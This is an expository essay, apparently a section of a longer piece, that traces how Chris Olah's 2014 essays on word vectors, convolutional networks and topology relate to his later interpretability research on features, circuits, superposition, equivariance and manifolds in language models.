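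Training can find the weights of the association module, but the order of the merges comes from English grammar, so the network's designer deserves part of the credit. Manning argues in *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning* that linguists and language researchers are the natural people to design such systems, and that the field should focus more on problems and architectures and less on beating records.

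### Does the argument need deep networks?

The paper that supplied Olah's analogy table supports the objection in *More Distributed Vectors* that word vectors don't require deep learning. Mikolov and colleagues removed the hidden layer to make training cheaper. Their CBOW model predicts a word from its neighbours, and their skip-gram model predicts the neighbours from the word. They compared these with two ordinary networks, using the same text and vectors of the same length:

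| Model | Hidden layer | Analogies of meaning | Analogies of grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | yes | 9% | 36% |
| Feedforward network | yes | 23% | 53% |
| CBOW | no | 24% | 64% |
| Skip-gram | no | 55% | 59% |

The "almost miraculous" table came from skip-gram, one of two models released together as word2vec. Ruder notes that the two models are technically not deep learning, because they are neither deep nor non-linear. *More Distributed Vectors* adds that a simpler method, Paragraph Vector, had also beaten recursive networks at judging sentiment.

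Olah's choice not to distinguish between ways of learning embeddings hid this difference. He asked why deep networks work and concluded that better representations "can pop out of optimizing layered models". The word vectors support the claim that representations emerge from training on a simple task, since skip-gram also learns its vectors that way, but they don't show that depth helps. The picture-and-word networks are better evidence that it does, because the Google versions relied on a deep image classifier, though Olah doesn't compare them with a shallow alternative.

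Later work traces the structure to language itself. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that the vectors for the twelve months form a circle both in simple word embeddings and in large language models. They attribute the circle to how often two months appear together in text, which depends only on the time between them. Shallow and deep networks can both learn this pattern, so the pattern alone can't explain what a deep network's extra layers contribute.

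### One group of neurons, applied everywhere

*Conv Nets* is about structure that a designer builds in before training. Olah starts with a network that decides whether an audio recording contains speech. A fully connected layer would link every neuron to every sample of the recording. But useful clues, such as the frequencies present at a given moment, are local, and the same clues are useful at every moment. A convolutional layer therefore applies one group of neurons, A, to a short window at each position:

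yₙ = A(xₙ, xₙ₊₁, …)

Here the x's are the samples and yₙ is the output at position n. Inside A is an ordinary layer, with weights, biases and an activation function. Suppose the recording has 100 samples, and A takes three at a time and computes four features. There are 98 positions for the window, so the layer has 392 outputs. The number of parameters (weights and biases) depends on how the neurons connect:

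| Type of layer | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 392 × 100 + 392 | 39,592 |
| Short windows, separate weights at each position | 98 × (4 × 3 + 4) | 1,568 |
| Convolutional | 4 × 3 + 4 | 16 |

Using short windows cuts the number of weights about 25-fold, and sharing the weights cuts it another 98-fold. The convolutional layer can't compute anything that the fully connected layer couldn't, because the larger layer could have most of its weights set to zero and the same 16 values repeated in the rest. The convolutional layer's advantage is in learning, because every recording provides 98 windows for adjusting the same few parameters. This agrees with the language essay's opening argument that the range of functions a network can represent doesn't explain its success.

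Olah compares A to a function that a programmer writes once and calls in many places, which saves work and reduces bugs. Reusing the same weights in this way is called weight-tying. The language networks also do this. The five-word network applies W to all five words, and a recursive network uses the same association module for every merge. In each case the designer assumes that the same computation is useful in every place. CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition*, a set of Stanford course notes, likewise attributes the reduction in parameters to an explicit assumption that the inputs are images.

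Convolutional layers can be stacked, with a second group of neurons, B, taking A's outputs as its inputs. Designers often put a max-pooling layer in between, which keeps only the largest value in each small block. If one of A's features has the values 0, 0, 5, 0 at four positions, pooling in blocks of two gives 0, 5. If the sound comes one step later, the values are 0, 0, 0, 5 and the pooled result is the same. If it comes one step earlier, the result changes to 5, 0, so pooling removes the effect of only some small shifts. Pooling also lets later layers cover more of the original recording. With windows of three, each neuron in B covers five samples without pooling and eight with it.

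For images, A takes a small square patch instead of a stretch of time. One of its neurons might detect horizontal edges, another vertical edges, and another contrasts between green and red. A can also have several layers of its own, as in *Network in Network* by Lin and colleagues (2013), which Olah mentions.

### The 2012 ImageNet network

Olah's main evidence that the design works is a 2012 network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton that transformed image recognition. *Modern Convolutional Neural Networks*, a textbook chapter, calls it AlexNet and describes it as the first large-scale network to beat conventional methods on a large vision challenge. It had five convolutional layers, with pooling between some of them, and three fully connected layers. It sorted photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. Olah reports that its first answer was right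 63% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing, and that the right answer was among its top five 85% of the time.

These figures don't show how much convolution contributed. Olah lists other factors: a very large dataset, graphics processors (GPUs) to train a large network, ReLU neurons, and dropout, a technique that reduces overfitting.

The first layer gives more direct evidence about representations. Krizhevsky and colleagues divided the early layers between two GPUs, which exchanged little information. Olah reports that the two halves specialised every time. Neurons on one GPU learned to detect black-and-white edges of various sizes and orientations, while those on the other learned to detect colours and textures. The detectors and the split arose from random starting weights and training on labelled photographs, without anyone programming them, much as word vectors arise from training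 a network to detect broken sentences. The split also depended on the architecture, because the designers had created the two separate halves. Olah noted a resemblance to the rods and cones of the eye, and researchers later studied such specialised branches in more detail.

The modular view explains how a network can handle a large image with relatively few parameters and why the same design suits sound, photographs and video, but it doesn't explain what the modules compute. The equation for yₙ holds whether the network is trained or has random weights. A programmer who calls a function normally knows what it does, but nobody writes the function A. Hadji and Wildes (2018), in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, found that theoretical understanding still lagged behind results. Olah shows what the neurons detect only in the first layer, where the weights apply directly to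 pixels and can be printed as small pictures. The weights in later layers apply to the outputs of other neurons, and he writes only that these layers can detect "higher-level, more abstract features".

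## Which of these ideas did Olah keep, and which did he drop?

On May 20, 2025, Olah commented on *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* that he had "tried really hard" to understand neural networks through topology. He had found it useful in places, but hadn't got much traction out of it in a decade. He had done better with the linear representation hypothesis and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as an edge or a concept. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that features correspond to directions in the network's representation space. A circuit is a group of connected features whose weights carry out an identifiable computation.

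### Why topology helped so little

Other people in the thread objected that topology ignores distances and angles, which networks rely on. One commenter, srean, wrote that telling a tabby cat from a tiger requires knowing about scale. Another, esafak, argued that people use networks to compare things by similarity, which requires a measure of distance. The post's author replied that distances in raw data mean very little, since pictures of a Coca-Cola can and a stop sign may have similar pixels.

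Olah had found something similar in *Visualizing MNIST* (October 2014), an essay on ways of drawing high-dimensional data. Two similar handwritten digits were 4.53 units apart in pixel space, while two very different ones were 12.0 apart, less than three times as far. So a network that classifies digits has to make the distances more informative. That change is geometric, and topology can't describe it. By Olah's own theorem, a tanh layer with non-singular weights is a homeomorphism, so it leaves the data's topology unchanged.

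Olah also wrote in the thread that linear representations "aren't necessarily in tension with the manifold hypothesis". He didn't explain why, but an invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a network represents a dog's age along one direction and its size along another. Puppies grow quickly and then stop, so the dogs lie along a bent curve in the plane of those two directions. A dog's position in the plane represents its age and size, and the curve is the set of positions that real dogs occupy.

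### From whole datasets to single neurons

Olah already sounds somewhat less committed to the manifold hypothesis in *Visualizing MNIST* than in the topology essay. He called it one popular theory, mentioned a rival idea that data form blobs with tentacles, and added that no one really knows. He hoped visualisation would lead to a deeper understanding of networks, and compared several methods by what they preserve. For example, multidimensional scaling is meant to preserve all the distances between points, while t-SNE is meant mainly to keep each point's neighbours close to it.

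In *Visualizing Representations*, from January 2015, he wrote that his real goal was to understand "the internal operations of deep neural networks". He explained that the topology essay's method of looking directly at representations works for networks with two or three neurons per layer, but useful networks are much wider. He therefore used t-SNE to draw the representations on a plane. When he tried this on a network that translated English into French, he found that the network grouped sentences mostly by their first word. This surprised him, though he noted that the network was at that point about to output its first translated word.

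He also wanted to compare different networks. Two networks' representations may differ only in the order of their neurons or by a rotation. Olah removed these differences by recording only the distance between each pair of data points. "Distance seems fundamental, here," he wrote. Stretching changes distances, but it had made no difference in his essay nine months earlier.

Olah described this approach as climbing a ladder of abstraction, from what a network does to one input, to what it does to all inputs, to the space of all networks. His later research was less abstract. In 2015 he and his colleagues at Google made pictures of what networks respond to, and their code became known as DeepDream, after its psychedelic images. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, recall that by 2017 the same techniques could show what individual neurons do. In 2018 Olah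 began trying to explain neurons by their weights.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) set out the resulting research programme while Olah was at OpenAI. It proposed studying individual neurons, and even individual weights, the way biologists study cells. It focused mainly on InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs, and made three speculative claims: features are the basic units of networks and correspond to directions, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks.

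Their clearest example is a family of neurons that detect curves, each in a different orientation. A curve detector takes input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, through a 5 × 5 grid of weights. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, so the later neuron responds when it receives short pieces of curve in the right places. Earlier detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights and suppress the later neuron. To test this explanation, the researchers set all the weights by hand according to the pattern, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

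Olah and colleagues call the third claim universality, a word Olah used in the language essay for a network's ability to approximate any function. Here it means that separately trained networks develop similar features. They found curve detectors in four image networks, along with neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other. They described this evidence as anecdotal, and it concerns only simple visual features.

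Single neurons also turned out to be unreliable units. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings connects to another with five, the weight between them could stand for any of 25 connections. Olah and colleagues attribute these mixed meanings to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. This is possible because a space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles.

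This change of scale is the main break with 2014. The topology essay examines how a tiny network changes the shape of a whole dataset, which Olah could show by drawing every point. *Zoom In* examines what one feature in a large network responds to and which weights produce it, which Olah and colleagues could work out without knowing the dataset's shape. Olah kept the word "representation" but changed its emphasis. In the 2014 essays, a representation is mostly an arrangement of data points, while the glossary of *Zoom In* suggests thinking of it as the collection of all the features in a layer.

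### Directions

The idea that directions have meaning has the clearest continuous history in Olah's work. In *Visualizing Representations*, he linked back to the word analogies in the language essay and used one of their difference vectors, from "woman" to "man", as a scale for word vectors trained on Wikipedia. The words furthest toward the masculine end included "tactical", "boss" and "midfielder", and those furthest toward the feminine end included "pregnancy", "nurse" and "actress". He thought the pattern reflected the culture that produced the text. In a footnote, he added that Google's experiments with pictures and words suggested that directions might have meaning fairly generally in good representations.

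A feature in *Zoom In* works the same way. Its value is a weighted sum of the neurons in a layer, so if the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and two neurons have the values 2 and 1, the feature has the value 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. *Zoom In* doesn't cite any of the 2014 essays, but it does cite a 2013 paper on word vectors by Mikolov and colleagues, whose research also supplied the analogies in the language essay. So Olah himself connected his 2014 work to his 2015 work, while the 2014 essays and *Zoom In*, from 2020, are connected by a common source. The claim also became much stronger, going from an observation about words to a proposal about the basic units of all networks.

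### Copies of the same neuron

In *Conv Nets*, Olah explained that a convolutional layer applies identical copies of a neuron at every position. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, found that networks also learn copies that nobody designed. For example, InceptionV1 has about ten rotated versions of its curve detector, circle detectors of different sizes, colour detectors for different hues, and mirrored pairs of dog-snout detectors. If one detector is a rotated version of another, the weights that produce it are usually rotated too.

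This is a form of equivariance, which means that transforming the input has a predictable effect on the representation. Suppose the ten curve detectors are spaced 36 degrees apart. Rotating an image by 36 degrees then moves the response from one detector to the next. In a convolutional network, shifting an image likewise moves the response to the copy of the neuron at the new position.

Olah and colleagues themselves connect equivariance with convolution. They note that a fully connected network trained on images learns the same edge detectors at many positions, and that convolution made this unnecessary by building in the copies. They also compare equivariance to finding one function pasted in many places throughout a program. This closely resembles Olah's comparison in *Conv Nets* of a reused neuron to a function that a programmer writes once, though they don't cite that essay.

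In 2014 Olah presented weight-tying as a way to help networks learn. In 2020 he and his colleagues also valued it for making research easier, since they could study one neuron per feature instead of tens of thousands of shifted copies. Someone who understands one member of a rotated family largely understands the others, although Olah and his colleagues warn that some members are wired slightly differently.

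They tested their account by training a network designed so that half its neurons had 16 rotated copies. As they had predicted, it learned detectors for curves, boundaries and fur like those in InceptionV1, but its accuracy was "abysmal" because they had not tried to tune it. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) describes the existing examples of learned equivariance as qualitative and sets out to measure the effect. It also notes that pooling and the edges of images can disturb even the equivariance that convolution builds in. In 2025, Olah recommended the 2020 article to a commenter in the topology thread who had brought up symmetry in physics.

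### Branches and boxes

*Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021), which Olah co-wrote, treats the split first layer of the 2012 ImageNet network as the earliest known case of a general phenomenon, in which neurons with related functions tend to gather in the same branch of a layer. Olah had described that split layer in *Conv Nets* in 2014, and the two accounts resemble each other because both start from the 2012 network. The 2021 paper also reports evidence that similar groupings exist in networks without branches. If so, dividing the 2012 network revealed an existing structure rather than creating it. Bozoukov's *Uncovering Branch-specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* later reported examples in five successive parts of InceptionV1, where similar features tended to appear in the same kind of branch.

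The diagrams in *Conv Nets*, which show boxes named A and B with A's outputs feeding into B, also look rather like early circuit diagrams, but only in hindsight. Olah used the boxes so that readers could ignore what was inside them, whereas circuit research starts by examining their contents, such as the curve detector weights in *Zoom In*.

### The return of manifolds

Five months after his comment on topology, Olah co-authored *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a paper about curved shapes inside a language model. The team studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text of a fixed width, such as an old email. The model receives text as a sequence of numbered chunks called tokens, with no picture of the page. To predict a line break, it has to count the characters in the current line, infer the allowed width from earlier lines,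 and compare the space left with the length of the next word.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's internal activity for each character count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between these averages, and the averages lay along a twisting curve in that six-dimensional space. The researchers also found ten features that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. The directions of these features mark points along the curve.

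A curve that bends through six dimensions can store 150 counts in vectors of similar length while keeping neighbouring counts distinct. On a straight line, the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1 for neighbouring counts to be distinguishable, and giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. A straight-line fit still accounts for 98.5% of the variation in the count, so a researcher who stopped there might miss the curve and conclude that the model stores the count along a single direction.

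The curve also makes it easy to find the end of a line. Each line-break token stores the width of the line before it on a similar curve. An attention head, a component that compares the current position with earlier ones, twists one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. In a simplified version, both numbers lie on a circle at two degrees per character, so a count of 42 is at 84 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100. If the head turns the count by 16 degrees, the two coincide and the match (the cosine of the angle between them) is 1. With a count of 20, the match is only 0.72. The same turn detects eight remaining characters for any width. If the model stored each number along a straight line, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep rising instead of peaking at the right place.

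One such head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads that turn the curve by different amounts. It represents the remaining space and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, which lets a flat boundary separate "break the line" from "continue". Such a boundary, built from average activity, ranked a real line break above a non-break about 91% of the time. The topology essay describes the same process on a smaller scale, in which layers reshape the data until a straight boundary can separate the classes.

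Three interventions show that the model uses these representations:

- Erasing the dimensions that hold the character count badly affected predictions only when the next token was a line break.
- In one test sentence, the current line had 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum", which didn't fit. Replacing the stored count with a different one, in only six dimensions, changed whether the model broke the line.
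- Inserting the symbols "@@" made a break much less likely, even though the line stayed the same length. These symbols mark the start of a section in lists of changes to code, and they drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break. Most of the 180 character pairs that the researchers tried had only a moderate effect.

The study covers one task in one model, and Gurnee and colleagues didn't work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. They also chose an easily measured variable and admit that the method would be harder to apply to more complex concepts.

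The study cites *Zoom In* and a 2023 note on feature manifolds by Olah and Joshua Batson, but none of the 2014 essays. It compares the counting features to the curve detectors of 2020, which divide up a range of angles similarly. Its manifolds are the shapes of single variables inside the model, whereas those in the 2014 topology essay were the shapes of whole classes of data, such as all pictures of cats, and Olah asked whether two classes were linked. Topologically, the counting curve is an ordinary line segment, and everything useful about it comes from its bends and angles, which supports the objection in the Hacker News thread. The study also fits Olah's remark there, since Gurnee and colleagues describe the same representation both as a manifold and as a set of features with directions. They needed the features first, as their early attempts to find the mechanism without them made little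 progress.

### When safety became part of the case

The topology essay, *Conv Nets* and the two visualisation essays don't give AI safety as a reason to understand networks. In January 2015, Olah hoped that understanding networks would let people make sense of kinds of data that the human mind can't grasp, instead of leaving them to computers. In *Zoom In*, he and his colleagues still made a scientific case, arguing that claims about circuits are falsifiable because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changing its weights will do.

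Olah was concerned with safety by 2016, when he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and others. By December 2021, safety was an explicit part of his published case for interpretability. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, he and his colleagues at Anthropic suggested that reverse-engineering language models could help explain existing safety problems and anticipate those of more powerful models.
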